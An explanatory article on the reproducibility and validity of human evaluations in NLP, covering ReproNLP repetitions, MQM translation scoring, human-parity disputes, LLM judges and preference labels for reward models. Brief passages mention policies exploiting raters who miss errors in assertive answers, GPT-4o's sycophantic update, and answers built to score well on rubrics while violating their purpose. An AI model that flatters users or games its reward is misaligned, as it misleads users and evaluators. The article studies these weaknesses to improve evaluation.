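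The team picked six experiments to repeat and found flaws in five. The problems they found included errors in scripts, mistakes in reporting and manual interference during an experiment. Thomson, Reiter and Belz described such flaws in a separate 2024 paper. Reiter (2024), in *common flaws in nlp evaluation experiments*, blames a research culture that puts too little emphasis on careful experiments, and suspects that evaluations with metrics may be just as bad.

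ReproHum therefore changed its plan. The team standardised the experiments, corrected them where necessary and assigned each one to two laboratories, so the two new runs could be compared with each other and with the original. The laboratories reported their results at ReproNLP, a yearly event for repeated evaluations.

### How far apart are two results?

ReproNLP measures the distance between scores with CV*, a version of the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) for very small samples. As *RecourseBench* (2026), which uses it outside language processing, gives the formula,

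CV* = (1 + 1/(4n)) × s*/|m|

where n is the number of runs, m is their mean score and s* is a standard deviation corrected for small samples. ReproNLP multiplies the result by 100.

In one experiment, raters scored the readability of questions and answers about children's stories from 1 to 5. The original raters gave a system 4.71 on average and the new raters gave it 3.85. Because the scale starts at 1, calculating CV* begins with subtracting 1 from both scores, which leaves 3.71 and 2.85, with a mean of 3.28. Their ordinary standard deviation is 0.608, and the small-sample correction raises it to 0.762. CV* is 100 × 1.125 × 0.762/3.28, or 26.14. With only two runs, CV* is almost exactly the gap between the two scores as a percentage of this mean (0.86 is 26% of 3.28).

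Belz and Thomson (2024), in *The 2024 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*, call a CV* of up to about 10 good, 10 to 30 medium and anything higher poor. By that standard the readability study did only moderately well, yet its ranking survived:

| Source of the questions and answers | Original | Repetition | CV* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 4.95 | 4.38 | 15.51 |
| New system | 4.71 | 3.85 | 26.14 |
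| Baseline system | 4.08 | 3.14 | 35.91 |

The new raters were stricter with everything, so the order stayed the same. The claim that the new system beats the baseline would still hold, but the claim that its text is nearly as readable as a person's would look weaker, because the gap between the system and the human text grew from 0.24 to 0.53.

CV* also depends on which end of the scale counts as zero. If 1 had been the best rating and 5 the worst, the same two opinions of the new system would have been recorded as 1.29 and 2.15, and its CV* would have been 119 instead of 26. For this reason, ReproNLP also reports correlations and the share of system pairs ranked in the same order in both runs. These measures are part of the QRA++ framework, which also has a measure for labels attached to individual texts.

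### The 2025 repetitions

*The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) reports eight repetitions of six experiments. Each repetition covered only one quality, such as readability, rather than the whole original study.

| Texts and quality judged | Raters per run | Mean CV* | Pairs of systems in the original order |
|---|---|---|---|
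| Summaries in another language, informativeness | 7 | 1.08 | 6 of 6 |
| Paraphrases, closeness in meaning | 120 in each repetition | 4.11 | 6 of 6 in both repetitions |
| Questions about children's stories, readability | 5 | 25.85 | 3 of 3 |
| Rewritten sentences, meaning preserved | 6 | 29.86 | 6 of 15 |
| Summaries of long documents, overall quality | 4 | 33.89 | 1 of 1, then 0 of 1 |
| Scientific definitions, factual errors | 2 | 58.71 | 1 of 3 |

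The top two studies used a scoring method that makes close agreement easier. For the summaries, raters marked the best of four as 1, the worst as −1 and the others as 0. The four systems' scores always add up to zero, so a strict panel can't lower all of them as the readability panel did. Even so, the scores were very close, at 0.26, 0.06, −0.13 and −0.18 in the original and 0.25, 0.08, −0.13 and −0.19 in the repetition.

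The experiment with rewritten sentences tested style transfer, in which a system changes a sentence's style but keeps its meaning. Raters gave scores on a slider from 0 to 100. The system that came first in the original, with 90.3, came last in the repetition, with 45.8, so all five pairs that included it changed order. The other four pairs whose order did not hold were between systems less than 1.5 points apart in the original, and almost any repetition might have reversed some of them. The repetition therefore failed mostly because of a large, unexplained disagreement about one system. The original paper gave its results only as a bar chart, so the laboratory had to recover the scores by counting pixels.

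In the worst case, two raters used the internet to help them check definitions of scientific terms for errors. In the original study, both raters found an error in 16%, 33% and 67% of the three systems' definitions. In the repetition, the figures were 57%, 51% and 54%, so the clear difference between the systems disappeared.

### When two repetitions disagree

Each repetition is only one experiment, and another laboratory may get a different result. Raters compared two systems' summaries of long documents and ranked the better one 1 and the other 2. The systems' average ranks were 1.38 and 1.57 in the original evaluation, 1.27 and 1.33 in the first repetition, and 1.49 and 1.46 in the second, which reversed the order.

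These results don't necessarily contradict each other, because each run had only about 65 comparisons. If the comparisons were independent, the margin of error on the original gap of 0.19 is about 0.23, so the original hadn't clearly shown which system was better. The second repetition's gap of 0.03 in the other direction is practically no difference. The raters also seem to have used ties differently. Without ties, the two average ranks must add up to 3. They add up to 2.95 in the original and the second repetition, which implies ties in about 5% of comparisons, but to 2.60 in the first repetition, which implies about 40%.

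Chance is a less convincing explanation for some of the 2024 results. Raters scoring meeting summaries for informativeness gave the reference summaries 4.70 out of 5 in the original study and 4.60 in one laboratory's repetition, but only 2.40 in the other laboratory's. The first repetition confirmed 18 of the 21 pairwise orderings. The second confirmed 12, and guessing would confirm about half.

In *ReproHum #0087-01*, Loakman and Lin (2024) report their own repetition of a human evaluation. Three PhD students ranked three explanations of the verdict on each of 40 claims by how well they covered the important points, with 1 as the best rank. The human-written explanations had an average rank of 1.58, and those from two systems had 1.83 and 2.03. The original evaluation gave the same order, with averages of 1.48, 1.68 and 1.89. One of the three students, though, preferred one of the systems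 to the human-written text. At a second laboratory, raters put the human-written explanations last, with an average rank of 2.18.

Even where the repeated evaluation ranked the systems in the same order, the rankings of individual texts were less stable. Loakman and Lin found a correlation of only 0.52 between the original and repeated rankings of single explanations. Preference labels for reward models are also judgements of single texts, so this result is more relevant to them than the agreement about whole systems.

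In the explanation study, both laboratories also recalculated the published averages from the original raters' responses. Belz and Thomson report that the two laboratories got different figures from each other, and neither matched the published ones. Repeating a calculation should be much easier than repeating an experiment.

### What reproducible evaluations have in common

Belz and colleagues combined 26 evaluations from the 2023, 2024 and 2025 rounds. Evaluations with more raters tended to be more reproducible. In 13 of the 14 with at least seven raters, CV* was below 23. Evaluations with only a few possible answers were also quite reproducible. Comparing texts gave a lower average CV* (16.35) than rating them one at a time (23.06).

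The two worst results came from tasks in which raters counted things. In one, two raters counted redundancies, and CV* was 149.72. In the other, more than 130 people in each run counted facts that contradicted the data, and CV* was still 84.78. These high values may be partly due to the formula. If raters find an average of 0.1 errors per text in one run and 0.3 in the next, CV* is about 100, although the averages differ by only one error per five texts.

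These patterns come from a small, varied set of experiments. The large panels often did simple comparisons, so it is hard to separate the effect of the number of raters from that of the task. A large panel also doesn't guarantee the same conclusion. In two 2024 repetitions of one evaluation, 96 and 90 raters judged which of two texts was more fluent. Each repetition confirmed only two of the original's four findings, but the repetitions agreed with each other on three. The original raters called 33–40% of the pairs equal, compared with 19–23% in the first repetition, so differences in how raters used ties may again partly explain the different results.

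### LLMs as referees

In 2025, Belz and colleagues asked LLMs to help settle the three cases in which human evaluations disagreed. For each text, they used as many different LLMs as there had been raters and gave them nearly the same instructions. Earlier work had found that LLMs tend to agree strongly with one of two conflicting human evaluations. Belz and colleagues assume that if the LLMs agree with each other, with the original and with one repetition, the other repetition is more likely to be the exception.

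For the scientific definitions, the LLMs found errors in 25%, 35% and 85% of the three systems' outputs, which supports the original order. For the rewritten sentences, the LLMs' scores don't clearly support either evaluation. They correlated better with the original scores (0.70) than with the repetition's (0.33), but were closer in size to the repetition's. For the summaries of long documents, the LLMs' ranking agreed with the original and the first repetition, but the two systems' average ranks, 1.33 and 1.35, were too close to show which laboratory was right.

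Using LLMs in this way also risks circular reasoning, because researchers trust LLM judges when they agree with people. Suppose an LLM judge agrees with half of a set of human evaluations, and researchers discard the other half as unusual. The judge then agrees with every remaining evaluation, though it is no better than before. Several LLMs that agree with each other may share a bias, and their training data may include the original papers.

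Belz and colleagues caution that a panel may have done its work well even if its results differ from the LLMs'. An LLM's verdict is still a reasonable cue to look for a mistake or run a third panel. For factual errors, an expert could check the disputed definitions, which would settle more than another vote.

### Datasheets, pilots and preregistration

Several remedies each prevent a different failure. The Human Evaluation Datasheet (HEDS) is a form on which researchers record details such as the number of raters, the possible answers and whether people judge a text alone or against its input. A completed form would have answered many of the questions ReproHum had to send to authors. A pilot run with a few raters might reveal a faulty script, which the form can't do. Researchers can also preregister a study by publishing their plan, including the rules for excluding raters, before they collect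 the results. This makes it harder to change the rules afterwards.

A power analysis calculates how many judgements a study needs. In the comparison of long-document summaries, the original raters preferred one system in about 60% of the cases that weren't ties. To have an 80% chance of detecting a preference that strong, a study needs about 190 independent comparisons. This one had 65, enough to reliably detect only a preference of about two to one or stronger. Even a study with 80% power will miss a real difference one time in five, so a single failed repetition is weak evidence against the original result.

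It is hard to find out how many researchers use these methods. Schmidtová, Mahamood and Dušek (2026), in *Never Truly Out of Fashion*, searched 24,291 NLG papers and found that the share with a human evaluation had stayed between 34% and 42% since 2018. They also tried to extract the numbers of raters and rated texts, but gave up because papers reported them too inconsistently to extract reliably. They didn't measure the use of datasheets, pilots, preregistration or power analysis.

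A survey's counts also depend heavily on its method. Schmidtová and colleagues found LLM judges in 224 papers from 2025, roughly one in eight, while Yang and colleagues put the share at 46%. Schmidtová and colleagues searched for an LLM's name followed by a word such as "evaluates", and they describe their counts as a lower bound. The two surveys also covered different sets of papers.

Conferences could require better reporting, and to some extent they do. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, compared the checklists that authors complete for two major venues, ACL and NeurIPS. Both cover the instructions given to human participants and their pay, but not statistical power. Researchers also discuss reproducibility far more often. Among the papers on evaluation methods that Dhar and colleagues reviewed, it came up in 15% of those from 2022–2024, compared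 with 1.7% of earlier ones. But *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026), a large analysis of human evaluations of long texts, finds that reporting frameworks haven't fully solved the underlying problems, even where researchers have adopted them.

### Collecting preference labels again

Nobody appears to have published a ReproHum-style repetition for reward models, in which new raters label an existing preference dataset or benchmark under the original instructions. The LLM audits of HH-RLHF checked for wrong labels, not whether new raters would give the same ones. Translation researchers are ahead because some WMT data has several rounds of human annotation. *From Guidelines to Practice* (2026) mentions that repeating data collection for other machine-learning tasks changed both the labels and the performance of the models trained on them.

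Repeating the evaluation would change many individual labels. Suppose that for every pair in a dataset, 75% of potential raters prefer answer A to answer B. Two evaluations that each use one random rater per pair will disagree on 37.5% of the labels on average, even though people's preferences haven't changed. If each label is instead the majority vote of three raters, the evaluations will disagree on 26%, and with nine raters on 9%.

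Random changes of this kind matter less for a reward model's overall accuracy. On a dataset as large as PPE, a model that always chooses A would score about 75% on either collection. But differences between the panels don't average out, however many pairs the benchmark has. If the new raters care more about brevity, reward models that favour short answers will rank higher. The normally trained reward models in the RewardBench 2 study scored so close together on PPE's votes that a modest change in the raters' taste could reorder them.

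Whether anyone could repeat the labelling depends on where the labels came from.

| Source of the labels | What a repetition would need | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| A program, as in RewardBench 2's Precise Instruction Following | The program and the answers | Few, because the result should be identical |
| LLMs, as in RewardBench 2's Factuality | The prompts and the exact model versions | Companies change or withdraw models |
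| Developers' manual checks, as in RewardBench 2's Safety | The written rules and a second checker | Unwritten decisions about borderline cases |
| Users' votes, as in PPE | The saved conversations and new voters | New voters didn't ask the questions |
| Paid raters, as in HH-RLHF | The instructions, the interface and similar raters | The original raters may be impossible to match |

A model's name isn't enough for the second row, because behaviour can change under the same name, as GPT-4o's did within days when OpenAI released its sycophantic update. New raters could judge the same pairs that users voted on, but they would have to guess what the person who asked the question wanted. If they disagreed with the user's vote, the cause might be this change of perspective rather than an unreliable label.

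Researchers can't tell from HH-RLHF's labels alone whether a surprising choice came from a careless rater or from a question on which people are evenly split. Publishing every vote with an anonymous code for the rater would let them investigate this without collecting new data.

Repeating part of the evaluation would be affordable. Loakman and Lin paid each student £15 to rank 40 sets of three explanations. If judging a pair of chatbot answers took as long as ranking one set, five new votes on each of 500 pairs would cost about £940. Long answers or expert topics would cost more. The benchmark's developers could then check whether the reward models rank in the same order under the new votes as under the old ones.

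For training data, a stronger test is to have two panels of raters label the same pairs, fit a reward model to each panel's labels, and train a copy of the same starting policy with each reward model. If the two trained policies differ more than policies from two runs with the same labels do, the choice of raters has affected the result.

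## Whose judgements should count, and of what?

Even if a second panel exactly reproduces the results of a human evaluation, both evaluations can be misleading. The raters may not know enough to judge the texts, or they may each have a different idea of what they are judging.

### Qualities without definitions

Howcroft, Belz and colleagues (2020), in *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation*, examined 165 papers that the main NLG conferences published between 2000 and 2019. The papers contained 478 evaluations of single qualities, under 204 names. The team used the definitions, the questions put to raters and other details to work out what each evaluation measured, and concluded that there were only 71 distinct qualities. "Fluency" had 15 meanings, including grammaticality, readability and resemblance to human writing. The papers gave no definition for 279 of the 478 evaluations, and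 didn't give the question that raters answered for 311.

The figure of 71 itself depends on the annotators' judgement. When they tested how consistently they could identify which quality an evaluation assessed, agreement was only 0.25 even among the five who agreed most, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They improved their guidelines afterwards, but many papers gave too little information for any guideline to help.

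In *The QCET Taxonomy of Standard Quality Criterion Names and Definitions*, Belz, Mille and Thomson (2025) compare three papers that all measured "fluency". One gave no real definition, one defined it as correct grammar, and one defined it as correct grammar and sound logic. "The tablets swallowed the doctor" is fluent by the second paper's definition but not by the third's, so two careful studies could rank the same systems in opposite orders. They propose 111 standard criteria, each defined by what makes one system better than another. Standard names would show which studies are comparable, but a developer would still have to decide which qualities matter.

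Papers also often omit which quality a metric is supposed to measure. Yang and colleagues checked 183 mentions of metrics in 50 papers, and only 21–36% included this information. Preference data for reward models can be even vaguer about what is being measured, because raters who are asked only to pick the better answer also choose the criteria.

### Scoring a translation by its errors

Despite its name, Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) is a scheme for human annotators, who list errors instead of giving an overall impression. In the version used in *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021), a translator marks up to five errors in each segment, usually a sentence, and gives each error a category and a severity. The penalty is 5 points for a major error, 1 for a minor one, and 0.1 for a minor punctuation error. A segment too garbled to annotate gets 25 points,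 the worst possible score.

Here is how a translator might mark the three translations from the BLEU example, in which the doctor advised taking the tablets before meals. Unlike with BLEU, a lower MQM score is better.

| Translation | Error | MQM | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| the doctor told her to take the tablets after meals | Mistranslation, major | 5 | 0.78 |
| take the tablets before meals | Omission, major | 5 | 0.37 |
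| her doctor said she should take the tablets before eating | Addition ("her"), minor | 1 | 0.29 |

If two other translators find nothing wrong with the last one, its final score is the average of 1, 0 and 0, or 0.33.

Changing the weights can change which translation ranks higher. If a major error counts for 5 points and a minor error for 1, a translation with one major error ranks below one with three minor errors. If a major error counted for only 2 points, the order would be reversed. Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it gave the best balance between stable rankings and clear differences between systems. That statistical reason doesn't show that readers would accept four awkward phrases to avoid one wrong instruction, and for medical advice they should probably accept many more.

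### Professionals and crowd workers

Freitag and colleagues used MQM to re-evaluate top entries from WMT's 2020 competition and included human translations as extra "systems". They also had crowd workers and a separate group of professional translators rate the same texts on a simple scale from 0 to 6. The table shows how five of the Chinese-English translations ranked.

| Translation | WMT's crowd workers | New crowd workers, 0–6 | Professionals, 0–6 | Professionals, MQM |
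|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human A | not rated | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Human B | 9 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| VolcTrans | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| THUNLP | 8 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| DiDi | 2 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

WMT's crowd workers ranked a professional's translation last of nine. But they compared each text with a reference instead of the Chinese source, so the first and last columns differ in more than the raters' expertise. The two middle columns are a fairer comparison because both groups used the same scale. Professionals scored Human B 0.26 points above VolcTrans, while crowd workers scored it 0.01 below. The professionals gave three ratings per segment and the crowd workers only one, but the extra noise is unlikely to have hidden a gap that large across 2,000 segments.

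The professionals produced nearly the same ranking with the simple scale as with MQM, so most of the change came from who judged, not from marking errors. Freitag and colleagues argue that MQM separates close systems better, citing the larger gap between DiDi and a Tencent system under MQM. But MQM scores are more spread out overall. The gap is 35% of the range across all eight machine systems with MQM, only slightly larger than the 29% with the simple scale. MQM's clearer advantage is that it records what was wrong.

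Non-experts also seem to prefer literal translations. Linguists wrote one English-German reference as a free paraphrase. It ranked last of ten in WMT's ratings, fifth with the new crowd workers and third with both groups of professionals, behind only the two other human translations. A reward model trained on the crowd's ratings would learn to penalise such translations.

Poor ratings can make a good metric look bad. For English-German machine translation systems, the metrics' average correlation with human scores was 0.54 with WMT's raters and 0.88 with the MQM annotators. But when human translations were added, the metrics' average agreement with the MQM ranking (Kendall's tau) fell from 0.64 to 0.12, because their scores didn't reflect the higher quality of the human translations.

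### Readers who look at the surface

Open-ended text is even harder for untrained raters to judge. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) asked 780 crowd workers whether a person or a machine had written the short stories, news articles and recipes they were shown. The workers were right 57.9% of the time when the machine was GPT-2 and 49.9% of the time, no better than guessing, when it was GPT-3. Yet with both models, about half of their answers were "definitely" human or "definitely" machine.

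In a sample of the readers' explanations, comments about form, such as spelling and style, were nearly twice as common as comments about content. Some readers took a feature such as formality as a sign of a human, while others took it as a sign of a machine. Clark and colleagues then tried three kinds of brief training on new groups. The best, which used practice texts with explained answers, raised accuracy to only 55%.

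Someone can judge the quality of a text well and still fail to identify its author. If GPT-3's recipes had been as good as the human ones, even a perfect judge of recipes might have had to guess which were which. The evaluators' explanations are more worrying than their 49.9% accuracy, because people who judge text by its grammar and tone will miss a factual error in a well-written answer.

### The dispute over human parity

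*Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (2018) reports that a machine-translation system translated Chinese news into English as well as professionals did. It defines parity as no statistically significant difference between human ratings of the machine and professional translations, so parity is easier to reach in a small or noisy study. If raters prefer the professional translation 55% of the time, the difference is significant with 1,000 ratings but not with 100.

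The original raters were bilingual crowd workers who scored single sentences. In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) gave the same translations to professional translators, as single sentences and as whole articles. One group saw the Chinese source and judged which version conveyed its meaning better, while the other saw only the English and judged which version was better written.

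| Judgement | Preferred the machine | No preference | Preferred the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning, single sentences | 49.5% | 9.1% | 41.4% |
| Meaning, whole articles | 37.0% | 11.0% | 52.0% |
| English, single sentences | 31.7% | 17.3% | 51.0% |
| English, whole articles | 22.0% | 28.5% | 49.5% |

Only the first row shows no significant preference. One article was about an app, and the machine translated the app's name in three different ways. Each translation might seem acceptable in a single sentence, but the three together would confuse a reader. The professionals therefore needed context as well as expertise to detect differences in meaning.

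Two other choices had favoured the machine. About half of the Chinese test sentences had been translated from English, which probably made them easier to translate back. Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, found no parity on text originally written in Chinese. The raters' expertise mattered too. Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020), in *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation*, report that two professional translators ranked the human version significantly above the machine's, while three language-processing researchers who weren't translators did not. Five raters are too few to measure the effect of expertise, but the result matches Freitag and colleagues' finding.

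*Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) raises a good objection to relying on experts. Most users of machine translation aren't translators, so perhaps parity should count if those users see no difference between human and machine translations. That is reasonable for minor differences in style, but not for errors of meaning. A patient who can't read the original won't notice that "before meals" has become "after meals", and could be harmed as a result.

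Machine translation has improved greatly since this dispute. *REBEAL* (2026), which uses WMT's MQM data, concludes that human references are no longer the best translations and that metrics do not reflect this.

### LLMs that agree with people more than people do

Experts disagree too. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that agreement between pairs of MQM raters was about 0.58 for English-German and 0.41 for Chinese-English, which was better than with simpler rating methods. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) finds that people have particular trouble with MQM's detailed error categories, and that for some languages and kinds of text, LLMs agree with people more than people agree with each other. It warns against concluding that LLMs can replace human annotators.

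The warning is sound. Suppose two annotators' scores correlate at 0.4 and their errors are independent. A scorer that measured true quality perfectly would correlate with either annotator at √0.4, or about 0.63. An LLM that reaches 0.45 therefore exceeds the correlation between the annotators but is still well short of what a perfect scorer would reach.

LLMs are nevertheless becoming useful for finding errors. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) describes an LLM evaluator that marks errors in translations as well as experts do, at about a twentieth of the cost.

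### Mistakes and differences of taste

Raters of chatbot answers disagree at least as often. In 2022, InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowd workers behind HH-RLHF about 63% of the time. The annotators for *DeepResearch RewardBench* had PhD-level training but agreed no more often until they discussed their rankings.

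Some of this disagreement comes from raters' mistakes. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (2024), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo had LLMs write answers that varied in assertiveness. Crowd workers overlooked more factual errors in the more assertive ones. Policies trained on approval can exploit the same weakness. Better-informed raters would help here, because a factual claim is right or wrong whatever the reader prefers.

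Other disagreements have no right answer. Zhang and colleagues, in *Diverging Preferences* (2024), traced most disagreements in the preference data they studied to causes such as vague prompts and different tastes in style, rather than careless labelling. If the prompt is "explain opportunity cost", a beginner may want an everyday example and an economics student a formal definition. An expert can check both explanations but can't tell which one the user wanted. Gehrmann adds that raters with different cultures and life experiences can have very different preferences, so a developer needs raters who resemble the intended users as well as raters who know the subject.

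Agreement between raters can't separate mistakes from differences in taste. Suppose 60% of people always prefer answer A and 40% always prefer B. Two random raters will agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). They will also agree 52% of the time if everyone chooses carelessly, picking A with 60% probability each time. Asking each rater the same question twice, far enough apart that they forget their first answer, would distinguish the two cases. People with settled tastes would repeat their choice every time, while careless raters would repeat it only 52% of the time.

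### What one score does to a 60–40 split

The Bradley-Terry model treats both cases alike. To predict that 60% of raters will choose A, it needs a reward gap of

r(A) − r(B) = log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41

The prediction is accurate, but optimizing the policy against it doesn't preserve the 60–40 split. Best-of-N picks A every time. In RLHF, with even starting odds and a weight β of 0.05 on the penalty for moving away from the starting policy, the ideal policy gives A more than 99.9% of the time. It would reproduce the split only if β were 1. A modest majority among the raters thus becomes near-unanimity in the answers, and if the same people are in the minority on many questions, they will rarely get the answers they prefer.

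Collecting more votes can make this worse. If the developer keeps every vote, the gap stays at 0.41. But if each label is the majority verdict of three raters, A wins 65% of the labels and the gap grows to 0.61. With nine raters, A wins 73% and the gap is 1.01. Majority voting is good at removing careless mistakes, but it also removes evidence of a real minority.

Votes also don't record how strongly people prefer one option. Suppose the 60% rate A at 7 out of 10 and B at 6, while the 40% rate A at 2 and B at 9. A wins the vote, but B has the higher average rating (7.2 against 5.0).

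Training a reward model for each group would avoid the compromise, and personalised benchmarks test such models. But the developer would then need to know which group each user belongs to. If a prompt is vague, it may be simpler to have the chatbot ask what the user wants.

### Rubrics

Rubrics are the closest thing reward models have to MQM, because they list separate criteria. Gehrmann notes that Google lists rubric scoring as an important part of training Gemini 2.5, and that such scoring works only if the criteria are clearly defined. Papers differ even in how they define "hallucination rate".

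*PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a shop's returns policy. An LLM judge told to reward "helpful, factual, and clear" answers may give a high score to a fluent reply that promises 60 days to return an item when the policy allows 30. A stricter criterion could cap the score of any answer that contradicts the policy. Roy and colleagues tested rubrics from six methods, including their own, on four sets of human preferences. They measured how consistently LLM judges applied each rubric, how well the judges predicted people's choices, and how easily a bad answer could get a high score. For the last test, one LLM wrote answers designed to score well while violating a criterion's purpose, and another checked whether they violated it.

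No method was best at everything. The rubrics with the highest agreement between judges reached 0.58, where 1 would be perfect. A method called Auto-Rubric had the most repeatable verdicts, but the same judge still chose a different winner in 13.9% of reruns. Auto-Rubric also resisted the planted answers best, although 30% of them succeeded.

Roy and colleagues then improved their own rubrics in two ways. They kept only the criteria on which the answers people preferred usually scored higher, which raised the judges' accuracy from 65.0% to 68.6%. Separately, they rewrote criteria to close loopholes, which cut the share of planted answers that succeeded from 46.4% to 36.0% and barely changed the agreement between judges. A policy in training would still have far more chances to find the remaining loopholes than the LLM that wrote the planted answers had.

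Some evidence also suggests that LLM judges don't follow their instructions closely. Gehrmann cites two studies in which more detailed instructions hardly affected a judge's performance, perhaps because it relied on its own idea of each quality. Roy and colleagues, however, write that scores depend strongly on the rubric. Both can be true, since a new rubric can change many individual scores without making the judge much more accurate. A developer can test whether a judge follows its rubric by reversing a criterion, such as by rewarding long answers instead of short ones, and seeing whether the scores change as they should.

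It also matters who writes the rubric. Five of the six methods, including *PReMISE*, derived their criteria from people's preferences. If the raters overlooked confident mistakes, a rubric derived from their choices may not penalise those mistakes. The sixth method started from descriptions of the task, and judges agreed with each other most when they used its rubrics. None of the six used criteria written by specialists in the subject, which would be the nearest equivalent of MQM. Specialists could say which errors matter in medical advice, but the weights would still be a choice, as they are in MQM, and so would any criterion about tone or length.

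### A translation metric built like a reward model

Translation researchers have also borrowed from reward models. *ReMedy* (Tan and Monz, 2025) is a translation metric trained on pairs of translations with the Bradley-Terry formula. Metrics such as COMET learn to predict each translation's human score, which is difficult when raters differ in strictness. If a strict rater gives two translations 60 and 70 and a lenient one gives them 85 and 95, the scores conflict, but both raters put the second translation 10 points higher. ReMedy learns from such differences, and it requires a wider gap in reward when the human scores are further apart. Meta tried this kind of margin for Llama 2 and then dropped it.

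Translations of the same sentence often differ only slightly, and training kept exaggerating those differences until the metric's scores became extreme. Tan and Monz therefore changed the method by adding a penalty for rewards above 3 or below −3. The table shows how often several scorers agreed with MQM annotators in WMT's 2022 data.

| Scorer | Parameters | Whole systems | Single texts |
|---|---|---|---|
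| COMET-22, single model | 0.5 billion | 82.8% | 54.5% |
| ReMedy, same base model | 0.5 billion | 85.8% | 55.4% |
| Skywork reward model | 8 billion | 80.7% | 49.8% |
| MetricX-XXL | 13 billion | 85.0% | 58.8% |
| ReMedy, largest version | 9 billion | 91.2% | 58.9% |

The first two rows are the best test of learning from pairs, because both metrics start from the same language model. The improvement was modest, especially on single texts. The largest ReMedy did much better on whole systems but scored about the same as MetricX on single texts.

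Skywork, a general-purpose reward model, did worst in both columns. On the 2023 data it was better than MetricX at comparing systems (92.4% against 90.7%) but worse on single texts (53.6% against 56.9%). So the training method carried over to translation better than the general reward model did. Learning from pairs can cancel out a rater's strictness, but it can't correct a preference for literal translations that raters share, because that preference also affects the differences between scores.
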